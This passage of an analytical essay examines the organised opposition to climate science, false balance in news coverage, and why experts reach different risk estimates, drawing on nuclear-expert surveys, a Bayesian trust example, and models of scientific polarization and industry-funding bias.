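The opposition gained allies in Congress in November 1994, when elections raised the Republican share of seats from 41.5% to 52.9% and gave the party control of committees and witness lists. The next year, a House subcommittee held hearings on whether scientists had distorted the evidence on ozone depletion, global warming and dioxins. At the first hearing, the Democrat Lynn Rivers asked the Republican John Doolittle what peer-reviewed research his doubts about ozone depletion were based on. He named Fred Singer, a retired professor of environmental science who was about to testify, and declined to get into "a mumbo-jumbo of peer-reviewed documents". Doolittle was doing boundary work of the kind Gieryn described, because he dismissed peer review as academic politics and so presented Singer as the honest scientist.

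Both camps also laid claim to the phrase "sound science". The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had fought the nuclear industry in the 1970s, ran a "Sound Science Initiative" to train scientists to talk to reporters about climate. Citizens for a Sound Economy Foundation, a conservative think tank, ran a "Campaign for Sound Science on Global Warming".

### Documents and hearings

In *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, McCright and Dunlap (2000) searched the websites of 26 conservative think tanks in early 1998, found 278 documents on global warming at 14 of them, and coded the 224 they could obtain cheaply. In 71% of the coded documents, the think tanks' writers attacked the evidence for warming. In 62% they warned that policies against it would do harm, and in 13% they predicted benefits from warming. The writers checked unwelcome findings harder than welcome ones, a practice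 called asymmetric scrutiny. They called the climate science too uncertain to act on, while presenting the economic damage from a treaty as more and more certain.

The timing of the documents fits the theory, with 27 in the sample from 1990 to 1995, 31 from 1996 and 166 from 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol. Elsasser and Dunlap (2013) also describe a campaign that intensifies when major policy seems imminent. But some of the surge may result from collecting the documents from websites. Few organisations had websites before the mid-1990s, and those that built one later may have posted their old books and long studies but not their old press releases. That would help explain why 23 of the 27 early documents were books, chapters or long policy studies. McCright and Dunlap also coded only one camp's documents, so their study cannot show whether environmental groups handled evidence more evenly.

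Their next study, *Defeating Kyoto* (McCright and Dunlap, 2003), followed five scientists who publicly doubted mainstream climate research: Sallie Baliunas, Robert Balling, Richard Lindzen, Patrick Michaels and Singer. All but Balling held positions at conservative think tanks. Together the five wrote 20 of the 224 documents, and 62 of the remaining 204 cited at least one of the five as an expert. The think tanks reprinted none of the scientists' peer-reviewed papers.

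McCright and Dunlap also classified 287 testimonies at 37 congressional hearings on global warming. They concluded that the 1994 election had given the sceptics an opportunity, but their yearly counts support a narrower conclusion.

| Testimonies | 1990–1994 | 1995–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, conservative think tanks and the five sceptics | 37 (7.4 a year) | 23 (7.7 a year) |
| The five sceptics alone | 7 (1.4 a year) | 6 (2.0 a year) |

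The opposition's share of testimony rose to 54% in 1997, mostly because far fewer other witnesses testified. Mainstream natural scientists testified 34 times in 1992 and once in 1997, when the five sceptics also testified once. That decline began before the Republicans took control, and hearings on the subject became rarer after Rio. The hearings on scientific misconduct are better evidence that the new majority helped the opposition.

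Democrats as well as Republicans blocked the treaty. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any agreement that set limits for the United States without setting them for developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Senators could support this resolution even if they accepted all the climate science.

### Money and networks

Robert Brulle's 2014 study, *Institutionalizing Delay*, is the best-known attempt to trace the opposition's funding. Brulle identified 118 American organisations that opposed action on climate change and obtained financial records for 91 of them. From 2003 to 2010, those 91 had a combined average income of just over $900 million a year. Brulle traced $558 million in grants over the whole period, only about 8% of that income, to 140 foundations, many of them conservative. Traceable grants from ExxonMobil's foundation and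 from foundations linked to the Koch brothers, who owned a large oil and chemicals business, fell after about 2007, while more money came through Donors Trust, a fund that lets donors stay anonymous.

Most of these organisations also worked on taxes, welfare or other subjects, and Brulle could not tell how much they spent on climate. A Guardian headline nevertheless presented the total as spending of up to $1 billion a year against climate action. Matthew Nisbet had tried to isolate the climate share in his 2011 report *Climate Shift*. He estimated that in 2009 environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy, and conservative groups and industry associations spent $259 million. Critics, including Brulle, disputed Nisbet's accounting. Neither study shows that one side prevailed simply because of its money, though how the two sides spent their budgets may matter more than the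 size of those budgets.

Justin Farrell mapped the opposition's connections in *Network Structure and Influence of the Climate Change Counter-Movement* (2016). His data covered 164 organisations, 4,556 people with ties to them, and 40,785 texts the organisations produced between 1993 and 2013. He compared those texts with about 25,000 from news media, presidents and Congress. Organisations with ties to ExxonMobil or the Koch foundations were more central in the network, and their language was closer to that of the media and politicians. In a companion paper, Farrell found that organisations with corporate funding were more likely to write polarizing texts.

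Similar wording does not show who influenced whom. An organisation may have picked up a phrase from a senator, or both may have got it from a newspaper. Donors may also have chosen organisations that were already prominent and combative. To show that the donations changed what the organisations wrote, a researcher would need to know what each would have written without them.

### The argument over motives

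In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued that members of a small group of scientists had emphasised uncertainty to delay regulation, as tobacco companies had done since the 1950s. They did so in disputes over tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone layer and then climate. The main figures were Frederick Seitz, Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Singer, physicists with careers in Cold War weapons or space research. Oreskes and Conway thought the motive was mainly political, because these men saw environmental regulation as a threat to free markets and a step towards socialism. Jastrow, Seitz and Nierenberg had founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to defend President Reagan's missile defence programme. The institute issued its first report on climate change in 1989, and other conservative think tanks followed.

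In an earlier version of this history, Oreskes and colleagues accused Nierenberg of playing down the danger of warming in a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report. Nierenberg's son Nicolas and two co-authors replied, using the committee's records to argue that the report's conclusions reflected a consensus among its members. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann accepted that the book was well researched but thought it too black and white. He argued that it wrongly assumed governments would have acted if nobody had confused the public. Grundmann has a point, because many governments that accepted the science also cut emissions slowly.

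In 1995, the Global Climate Coalition's technical advisers drafted a briefing that called the potential effect of human emissions on climate "well established and cannot be denied" and rejected the main contrarian theories. The New York Times reported in 2009 that the coalition's managers had the section on those theories removed before approving the document. The coalition continued to stress doubt in its public materials. The deletion is better evidence that the coalition distorted the science than any motive it had for doing so.

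### How far the pressure reached the science

Climate scientists spent these years answering accusations of alarmism, and some researchers suspect that the accusations made the scientists too cautious. Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued this in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013). They compared earlier predictions with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated several changes, including sea level rise. IPCC projections had implied a rise of about 2 millimetres a year from the early 1990s, but satellites measured about 3.2 millimetres. The IPCC's 2007 report then projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out possible rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets because nobody could model them well.

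Brysse and colleagues attributed such caution mainly to scientists' norms of restraint, which make dramatic claims feel unprofessional. They thought outside attacks might reinforce these norms. Scientists would follow them even without an opposing camp, so underestimates alone do not show that the conflict distorted the science. The omission in 2007 also has a technical explanation, which the IPCC stated openly.

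Temperature forecasts fit this pattern less well. Hansen's 1988 study had three scenarios, and he called the middle one, scenario B, the most plausible. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared it and 16 other projections with observations. Scenario B had predicted about 50% more warming than occurred between 1988 and 2017. Most of the error came from the assumed emissions. Hansen had expected more methane, and more of the refrigerant gases that governments then phased out to protect the ozone layer. Once Hausfather and colleagues corrected for such differences, 14 of the 17 projections, including Hansen's, were consistent with the record. In testimony to a House committee in 1998, Michaels had shown only scenario A, the highest of the three, and declared the forecast a failure.

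Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues argued in *Seepage* (2015) that climate scientists had adopted their opponents' framing by referring to a "pause" in warming after 1998. They proposed three psychological reasons. People stereotyped as alarmist may overcompensate, people may overestimate how many colleagues share an opinion they hear constantly, and people tend to assume that propaganda affects others but not themselves.

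The pause in warming depended heavily on the starting date chosen. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a warming trend of 0.05°C per decade for 1998 to 2012, less than half the long-term rate. But 1998 was an exceptionally hot El Niño year, in which the Pacific releases heat into the air. The 15-year trend starting in 1996 was 0.14°C per decade. Every year from 2015 to 2024 was hotter than any year before 2015.

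John Fyfe and colleagues replied in 2016 that the early 2000s slowdown was real and worth studying because most models had failed to reproduce it. The co-authors included Michael Mann and Benjamin Santer, two of the climate scientists whom contrarians had attacked most. Lewandowsky and colleagues argue persuasively that "pause" was a bad name for a short fluctuation. But they did not observe their three mechanisms in climate scientists, and scientists normally try to explain mismatches between models and measurements. The opposition probably had more effect on the vocabulary and the attention given to the subject than on anyone's estimate of long-term warming.

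### The dispute over high-end scenarios

Critics have also accused climate researchers of the opposite fault, exaggeration. Their best evidence concerns RCP8.5, one of the emissions scenarios researchers use to estimate damage late in the century. Its designers meant it to represent the high end of what might happen without climate policy, but many later authors called it "business as usual". Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this label in Nature in 2020, pointing out that the scenario required a roughly fivefold increase in coal use by 2100.

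The choice of scenario makes a large difference to estimates of damage. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a best estimate of 4.4°C of warming late in this century under SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. The UN Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that policies then in place would lead to about 2.8°C. If damage rises with the square of warming, as some economic models assume, 4.4°C of warming does about two and a half times as much damage as 2.8°C.

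Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie went further in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021), arguing that science had failed to correct itself across the field. They attributed this mostly to habit and to the way research groups share scenarios, and did not allege a plot. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues had defended RCP8.5 in 2020, noting that its cumulative emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the real total. Hausfather and Peters replied that this match depended on land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were already falling below the scenario's path. Other defenders argue that a strong signal makes physical effects easier to detect in models, and that warming soils and forests might release more carbon than expected.

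Those are good reasons to run an extreme scenario, but not to call it the expected future. The critics have largely won the argument. The IPCC said in 2021 that such high emissions had become unlikely, and the next generation of scenarios has a lower maximum.

Climate scientists can err on the side of least drama and still overuse RCP8.5. Brysse and colleagues were mainly concerned with how the planet responds to a given amount of warming, whereas the RCP8.5 dispute is about how much people will emit. The same study can therefore underestimate ice-sheet loss while assuming too much coal use.

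### The opposition in 2025 and 2026

The opposition is no longer mainly American or corporate. Furuta and Bromley (2025), in *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, tracked the worldwide growth of organisations opposing climate action from 1990 to 2018. They emphasise cultural reaction over economic self-interest, arguing that as concern about climate spreads into more areas of society, it provokes more people to organise against it. However, a count of organisations is weak evidence of why their members joined. Stanford University (2025) reports that many of the groups now present climate policy as a threat to a way of life, and that some have links to campaigns against vaccines or for traditional gender roles. Researchers increasingly study the opposition's claims alongside other online falsehoods, as Stecuła, Cook and colleagues (2025) do in *Understanding the Political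 and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation*.

Brulle (2020), in *Denialism*, describes a loose network in which think tanks and companies work on different timescales, from endowing university posts to fighting a single bill. He argues that one of its main effects has been to divide politicians and the public by party.

In the United States the opposition now has allies at the top of government. In May 2025 President Trump criticised federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 in an executive order on scientific standards. That July the Department of Energy published a report by five authors who had long questioned mainstream conclusions, among them Ross McKitrick, one of the critics of Mann's temperature reconstruction. More than 85 scientists wrote a detailed rebuttal, and in September the National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases had grown stronger since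 2009. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency nevertheless repealed its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health, on which federal limits for vehicle emissions depended. The agency based the repeal mainly on a new reading of the law rather than on the opposition's scientific arguments.

### When balance misleads

The climate scientists and environmental groups were right about the central fact that the planet is warming and human emissions are the main cause. Treating the two camps as equally credible on this point misrepresents the evidence, an error known as false balance.

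For *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff sampled 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains it. Reviews of the research literature have since put agreement on human-caused warming at 97% or higher. If 97 of every 100 climate scientists agree, two picked at random will disagree with each other only about 6% of the time, so a producer who always books one from each side makes disagreement look far more common than it is. Newspapers now balance the two views this way less often. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) examined 4,856 articles from five countries, published between 2005 and 2019, and found that about 90% represented the science accurately.

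Correcting false balance on a particular claim does not mean believing one camp about everything. The evidence that people are warming the planet does not settle how fast the ice sheets will melt or what a carbon tax would cost. Hausfather and Peters's criticism of RCP8.5 remained sound after the White House took it up.

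## Why experts with the same evidence reach different risk estimates

Oceanographers in California proposed to measure global warming by timing sounds as they crossed the ocean, because sound travels faster through warmer water. Biologists and environmentalists objected that the noise might hurt whales. The National Research Council studied the question and could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took the council's report as permission to go ahead, while the biologists thought it supported their objection.

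Sarewitz, who coined the term "excess of objectivity" for disputes in which each side has sound evidence, uses this case to argue that scientists' training influences which facts they find important. The oceanographers wanted a good measurement of warming, and the biologists worried about animals that people were already harming. Neither group had to misread the report to reach its conclusion. Similarly, a geneticist who designs crops tends to think about the expected benefits of the new genes, while an ecologist tends to think about unplanned effects on wild plants. Sarewitz's claim is that each way of studying nature suits some values better than others, not that everyone in a discipline has the same values.

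Nobody can use all the facts about a complicated problem, so everyone has to select. In 2004, someone who wanted to cut greenhouse gas emissions could cite models in which warming made extreme weather worse, while someone who preferred better land-use planning could cite research that attributed rising storm losses mainly to where people lived and built. Both bodies of work were respectable, and the researchers behind them rarely read each other's work.

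Some facts seem to conflict only because of errors that nobody has found yet. One of Sarewitz's examples of competing facts was the mismatch between thermometers, which showed clear warming at the surface, and satellites and weather balloons, which showed much less warming higher up. In 2006 a US government assessment reported that scientists had found errors in the satellite and balloon data, and that correcting them removed most of the global discrepancy.

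Experts can also disagree about how uncertain they are. In 2001 the IPCC put climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, at 1.5 to 4.5°C, based on the spread among 15 models. Another group fitted a simple model to the past century's temperatures and got a 90% range of 1.0 to 9.3°C. The IPCC narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021, after about four decades. Sarewitz was therefore too pessimistic in this case when he argued that more research and more participants tend to widen such ranges in a heated controversy.

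### The Florida vote count

Sarewitz compared environmental disputes to the American presidential election of 2000, which was decided by the result in Florida. George W. Bush led Al Gore there by about 1,800 votes out of almost six million in the first count, and by 537 in the final certified result. Officials had left out more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show votes for more than one candidate or for none.

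Sarewitz imagined asking neutral experts to resolve the disputed 2000 presidential vote in Florida. Statisticians would estimate how often each type of voting machine failed, and psychologists would study whether the ballot layout had confused people. Someone would still have to decide whether to count what voters had intended or only what they had clearly marked. The two parties would want different answers, because many of the rejected ballots came from mostly Democratic precincts. An unofficial recount sponsored by the Miami Herald found that either Bush or Gore could have won, depending on the standard for a valid ballot. The courts settled the election in 36 days without establishing the true count, and most Americans accepted the result.

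The comparison illustrates well how a value judgement can be hidden inside what looks like a measurement, but it is less convincing as a guide to settling disputes about risk. An election only has to produce a winner whom people accept, and a court can provide one, but a ruling can't change how often a reactor leaks. Even in Florida, careful counting could have given an answer once somebody had chosen a standard for valid ballots.

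Sarewitz proposed a "quiet period" for deadlocked controversies, in which politicians and the public would argue openly about values. Anyone who made a scientific claim in a public forum then would also have to state their values and interests. Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, objected that this reintroduced the distinction between facts and values that Sarewitz had just shown to be blurred. They wanted scientists and the people who use their results to discuss how social conditions shape scientific knowledge.

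In *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, Sarewitz and Pielke (2005) answered that most scientists have neither the time nor the incentive to study the sociology of science. They argued that political conflicts end when one side gains enough power to win or when somebody finds an option both sides prefer to continued fighting, not because the two sides come to agree about philosophy.

That practical point is fair, but it does not address the inconsistency. A better defence is that a rule can require people to state their values together with their facts without assuming that anyone can separate the two. The residents' board in Cambridge is a problem for both proposals, though, because its members settled a dispute about recombinant DNA by listening to testimony, much of it from scientists, without needing a quiet period or a theory of knowledge.

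### What surveys of nuclear experts found

Researchers have used surveys to test whether experts' views of risk vary with their discipline, job or politics. *Nuclear Power: The Decision Makers Speak* (1983) reports on a questionnaire that Cohen and Lichter mailed in October 1980 to 472 people they considered the most important in American nuclear policy, of whom 274 replied. Among the leaders of activist groups, 83% called the accidental release of radioactivity from reactors a very serious problem. In every other group, including regulators, financiers, members of Congress and outside experts, 15% or less said the same.

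Only 12 activists replied, so the 83% represents ten people. Cohen and Lichter had also picked them because they led environmental and antinuclear organisations, which makes their opposition unsurprising. Some of the outside experts worked for companies that served the nuclear industry, so they were not fully independent of it.

Most of the activist leaders rated 11 of 13 listed problems, from reactor design to sabotage, as very serious. Cohen and Lichter suggested that such broad concern might result from opposition to nuclear power rather than cause it. That is plausible, but support for nuclear power might also explain why almost none of the 127 people from the industry found the risks unacceptable.

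The activists also differed from the rest over what should guide nuclear policy. All of them rated environmental considerations as very important, and 83% said the same of moral ones. Most of the other groups put engineering and economics first, so some of the disagreement was about which question to ask.

Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith compared scientists with each other, which is a better test of Sarewitz's argument. In their survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers, published in 1993, life scientists saw more nuclear risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. This fits Sarewitz's argument, and he cites the study. But the difference could also arise because people choose disciplines that suit their values, or because a nuclear engineer is much more likely than a botanist to have a job that depends on reactors.

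*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) describes a sample of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, probably the same one. About 28% of these scientists thought transporting nuclear waste posed "a lot of" or "extreme" risk, compared with 65% of the general public in the two states and 71% of members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. Sandia National Laboratories, which worked on nuclear waste for the government, paid for the study.

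Respondents to these surveys were not asked for a probability. If two engineers both think a waste shipment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking, one may still tick "some risk" and the other "a lot of risk". The surveys therefore show that groups of experts judge the danger differently, but not how far the groups' probability estimates differ.

### Does concern about risk stand in for ideology?

Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, argued that for some elite groups, worry about new technologies was partly a substitute for deeper criticism of American society. On this view, a left-wing journalist who calls reactors unsafe is also objecting to the corporations that build them. They also argued that journalists' politics influenced coverage of nuclear energy, and that this coverage misled the public about what scientists thought.

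In *Ideology and Elites' Perceptions of the Safety of New Technologies*, Plutzer and colleagues (1998) surveyed scientists, journalists and federal policymakers by telephone and found that ideology was related to judgements of safety in all three groups. They were testing Rothman and Lichter's theory, which they took to imply that journalists would be the most sceptical about safety because they were the most liberal, and that scientists would be free of ideological bias. A small difference between professions remained after they controlled for ideology and other characteristics.

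Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found a different result in Colorado and New Mexico. Ideology was an important predictor of how state legislators saw the risk of nuclear waste, but not of how scientists saw it. The two studies covered different technologies and different people, so both may be right. Scientists' politics may matter more for technologies they know little about, although neither study tested that.

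Rothman and Lichter were probably right that ideology plays some part, but they applied the idea mostly to fear of reactors, as an expression of distrust of corporations. Confidence in reactors could likewise express approval of corporations. A correlation with ideology also doesn't show which side has the better estimate. Political identity has a stronger and better documented effect on the general public, for whom it involves loyalty to a group as well as beliefs about society.

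### How distrust blocks learning

Jenkins-Smith and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 1 to 10, how much they trusted various sources on nuclear and chemical waste. Sierra Club members gave spokespeople for nuclear power plants an average of 2.4, and members of business associations gave them 4.1. People who trust a source to different degrees will learn different amounts from the same report.

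In an imaginary example, Nora thinks there is a 0.90 chance that a waste site is dangerous, and Paul thinks the chance is 0.10. Both read reports from a laboratory that may be honest or may have been captured by the industry. An honest laboratory gives the right answer 90% of the time, while a captured one always reports that the site is safe. Nora and Paul both start out believing there is a 0.50 chance that the laboratory is honest, and both apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

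| Reports so far | Nora: chance of danger | Nora: chance laboratory is honest | Paul: chance of danger | Paul: chance laboratory is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| One "safe" | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Two "safe" | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Ten "safe" | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

If Nora had been certain that the laboratory was honest, the first report would have cut her estimate to 0.50 and the second to 0.10. Her estimate barely moves because she thinks the laboratory is equally likely to be honest or captured, and a captured laboratory always reports "safe". If the site is dangerous, an honest laboratory reports "safe" 10% of the time, so the overall chance of a "safe" report is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.55. If the site is safe, an honest laboratory reports "safe" 90% of the time, so the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.95. The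 report therefore multiplies her odds of danger by 0.55/0.95, about 0.58. A report from a laboratory known to be honest would multiply them by 0.1/0.9, about 0.11.

The first report also leaves Nora trusting the laboratory less than Paul does. She expected an honest laboratory to warn her, so "safe" makes her suspect that it is captured. Paul expected to hear "safe" and loses little trust. They began with the same opinion of the laboratory and read the same sentence, and neither made a mistake in reasoning.

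After the second report, each further "safe" report raises Nora's estimate of the danger. An honest laboratory would make an error about once in ten reports, so a long run of "safe" reports makes it more likely that the laboratory is captured. A captured laboratory never gives a warning, so if Nora saw nine "safe" reports and one warning, she would know that the laboratory was honest, and her estimate would fall below one in a million. An honest laboratory at a safe site would therefore convince her eventually, because at some point it would give a warning by mistake.

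Real institutions are harder to judge than the laboratory in this example. A company could publish an occasional mild warning to look honest, and a laboratory may be captured on one subject and reliable on another. Nora's caution also protects her from being misled if the laboratory is captured. The example shows only that distrust can keep two careful people's risk estimates apart for a long time, even when the source deserves their trust.

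### A model of scientific polarization

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, asked whether distrust could divide a scientific community whose members share evidence and goals. Their motivating example was Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. Most doctors think a short course of antibiotics cures it, and trials have found no benefit from long courses. A minority believe the infection can persist and that long courses help. Both groups want patients to get better and can read the same studies, but the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority suspect the majority of serving industry interests.

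Earlier models could produce polarization. In one by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, people repeatedly average their opinions with those of others but ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. Separate clusters of opinion form as a result. When Hegselmann and Krause added a true answer to the model and gave everyone even a slight pull towards it, everyone eventually reached it. O'Connor and Weatherall wanted to know whether polarization could persist when everyone gathers real evidence.

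In their model, each scientist chooses between two actions, such as two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round, scientists whose belief is at least 0.5 try B a fixed number of times, and the rest use A. They then all see each other's results and revise their beliefs. Only trials of B provide new information, so scientists who prefer A depend on colleagues who disagree with them for evidence.

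If everyone takes all results at face value, the community always reaches a consensus, usually on B. O'Connor and Weatherall then let scientists doubt results from colleagues who disagree with them. Suppose Ian reports evidence *E* to Jill, who is considering the hypothesis *H* that B is better. Jill revises her belief by a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for evidence that may not be real:

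new *P*(*H*) = *P*(*H* | *E*) × *t* + *P*(*H* | not *E*) × (1 − *t*)

Here *t* is the probability Jill gives to *E* having really happened, and it depends on how far Ian's belief is from hers:

*t* = 1 − min(1, *m* × *d*) × (1 − *P*(*E*))

In this formula, *d* is the distance between their beliefs, *m* sets how quickly trust falls with distance, and *P*(*E*) is how likely Jill thought the evidence was before she heard about it. The two formulas combine into something simpler. If *w* is the smaller of 1 and *m* × *d*, then:

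new belief = (1 − *w*) × belief under full trust + *w* × old belief

In an example from O'Connor and Weatherall, Ian starts with 0.60 confidence that B is the better option, and Jill starts with 0.30. Ian tries B ten times, succeeds seven times and rises to 0.88. If Jill trusted him fully, his results would take her to 0.68. But she discounts his results because they disagree, and with *m*, which controls how strongly she does this, set at 2, she reaches only 0.45. They now differ by 0.43, so she will discount his next results even more. A second set of equally good results would raise her confidence by only 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the first. If Ian had reached 0.99 while Jill was still at 0.45, she would have ignored his results.

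They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with communities of 2 to 20 scientists. Overall, 50% of the runs ended in stable polarization, 40% in agreement on the better treatment and 10% in agreement on the worse one. Higher values of *m* led to more polarization and left more scientists with the false belief. When *m* was 1, trust never fell to zero and the community always reached agreement, though this typically took two or three times as long as with full trust.

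In another version, Jill is so suspicious of distant colleagues that their evidence in favour of B makes her think worse of it. To get this behaviour, O'Connor and Weatherall removed the cap of 1 on *m* × *d*. Polarization then became slightly more common, and the doubters moved towards certainty that B was worse.

O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking the percentages too seriously, because they depend on which settings the researchers try. They also count a run as polarized even if only one scientist among 20 holds out, so a polarized run doesn't always contain two camps. The more important result is that polarization is stable only if people entirely ignore those whose beliefs are far enough from their own. If they always keep a little trust in each other, they eventually agree as evidence accumulates.

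The discounting rule is also hard to defend as good reasoning, because the order of the evidence affects the conclusion. Suppose *m* is 2 and a doctor at 0.60 hears from two colleagues at 0.95, one with a good result for B and the other with an equally strong bad result. If she fully trusted them, each result would change her odds fifty-fold, and she would return to 0.60 in either order. Under the discounting rule, she ends at about 0.36 if she hears the good result first. If she hears the bad result first, she drops to about 0.43 and stays there, because she is now too far from the other colleague to listen. Nora and Paul do not have this problem, since Bayes' rule gives the same answer in any order. O'Connor and Weatherall call their rule justifiable rather than rational, and it is quite realistic as a description of how busy people decide whom to believe.

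A follow-up paper, *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), models scientists who hold several beliefs at once, and finds that distrust can sort them into factions that disagree on more than one question. Another follow-up, *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), examines a rival cause of polarization, the wish to act like one's colleagues. Distrust and conformity call for almost completely different remedies, so a real community would first have to find out which one is dividing it. The second paper describes its finding as a "how-possibly" result. The same is true of all these models, which show that a mechanism could divide honest experts, but not that it divided any particular group.

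### How funding can shift a field without corrupting anyone

In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, all the data are sound, so distrust can only do harm. They point out that the assumption of sound data is often false in real life, and cite the research committee that tobacco companies set up in 1954, which selectively shared misleading results. Scientists who trusted that committee's data would have been worse off.

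*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a harder case, in which every scientist is honest and the field still goes wrong. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these set off most heart attacks. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

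Cardiologists disagreed from the start about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to measure deaths, which was expensive and took years. Others, such as Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker method. Those researchers published more, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became standard. When one of them found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts.

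Holman and Bruner say that Morganroth favoured the same method before and after he worked with industry, and that some industry-funded researchers later helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger. They conclude that the companies did not have to change anyone's mind. But the researchers did have conflicts of interest, and a case history cannot show how much of the damage those conflicts caused. Holman and Bruner therefore built a model in which funding does not affect what any individual believes or chooses to test.

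The model again has two actions. Action A, withholding the drug, succeeds with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.50, and action B, giving the drug, with probability *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.45. Researchers use different methods, so each gets somewhat different success rates, which the model draws from normal distributions centred on *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> with variance σ². A higher variance means a greater diversity of methods. The industry funds researcher *i* if that researcher's method makes the drug look good enough:

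*p*<sub>B</sub> for researcher *i* > *p*<sub>B</sub> + *T*

If the threshold *T* is 0.03, the industry funds anyone whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48%. With a standard deviation of 0.03, about one researcher in six would qualify. Researchers start with 50 to 100 trials per round, and funding adds *F* more. In each round there is a 2% chance that somebody leaves the field. The newcomer who replaces them copies the method of an existing researcher *k* with this probability, where *E* is the number of trials a researcher runs per round:

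*E*<sub>k</sub> / (sum of *E* over all the other researchers)

Suppose that 18 researchers run 75 trials each and a funded researcher runs 175. If a newcomer chooses whom to copy in proportion to the number of trials each researcher runs, the chance of copying the funded one is 175/1,525, or 11.5%. Without the extra money, it would be 5.3%. Funded researchers therefore train more of the next generation, in addition to influencing their colleagues by producing more data.

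In simulations with 20 researchers, even modest industry funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better action, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. This happened only when the researchers used different methods, because the industry could then favor some researchers over others on that basis. Many philosophers of science regard such diversity as a protection against bias.

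The result depends on two assumptions that favour the industry. The first is that researchers accept each other's data without correcting for differences in method, and the second is that newcomers copy the most productive researchers without checking whether their methods are sound. In the real case, researchers eventually questioned the method and ran a trial that counted deaths. The model includes nothing like this trial, so it is more useful for explaining how a field can go wrong than how it recovers.

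Holman and Bruner also added an independent funding agency to their model. When the agency gave grants to the most productive researchers, the bias got worse, because industry money had already made the researchers that industry favoured more productive. When the agency ignored industry-funded work in judging productivity, the research community did significantly better.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, doubted that a real agency could do this, since researchers often disclose their funding poorly. They also objected that the industry in Holman and Bruner's model knows in advance how often each researcher's method will favour the drug, which nobody could know. In their own model, the industry starts without this knowledge and learns whom to fund from each round of results. It still shifted the consensus, and did so more easily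 when methods were more diverse. An agency that gave out grants at random largely cancelled the effect. Random grants would also support weak projects, so a funder would have to decide how much waste to accept.

Clinical research gives this explanation some support. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite reviews in which industry-funded studies reached conclusions that favoured the sponsor more often than independent studies did, although the industry-funded studies' methods were at least as good by the usual checks. That pattern could come from selective funding, unpublished negative results, or trials that compare a new drug with too low a dose of an old one.

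A similar problem affected estimates of how fast water moves through Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. Water could corrode the containers and carry radioactive material away. For more than a decade, studies sponsored by the Department of Energy, which wanted to build the repository, put the flow at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year, low enough for the site to meet safety standards. Daniel Metlay, whose account of the case Sarewitz retells, found no sign of fraud. He thought the department's scientists had little incentive to question a low figure and probably did not notice that this influenced them.

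Under pressure from outside reviewers, the department dug a tunnel to sample the rock. Water 300 metres down contained radioactive traces of nuclear weapons tests, so some of it had reached that depth from the surface in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then gave estimates that together implied a 95% range of 1 to 30 millimetres a year, almost entirely above the old range. Later attempts to repeat the measurements gave inconsistent results.

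## How the dispute over nuclear power shaped reactor risk estimates

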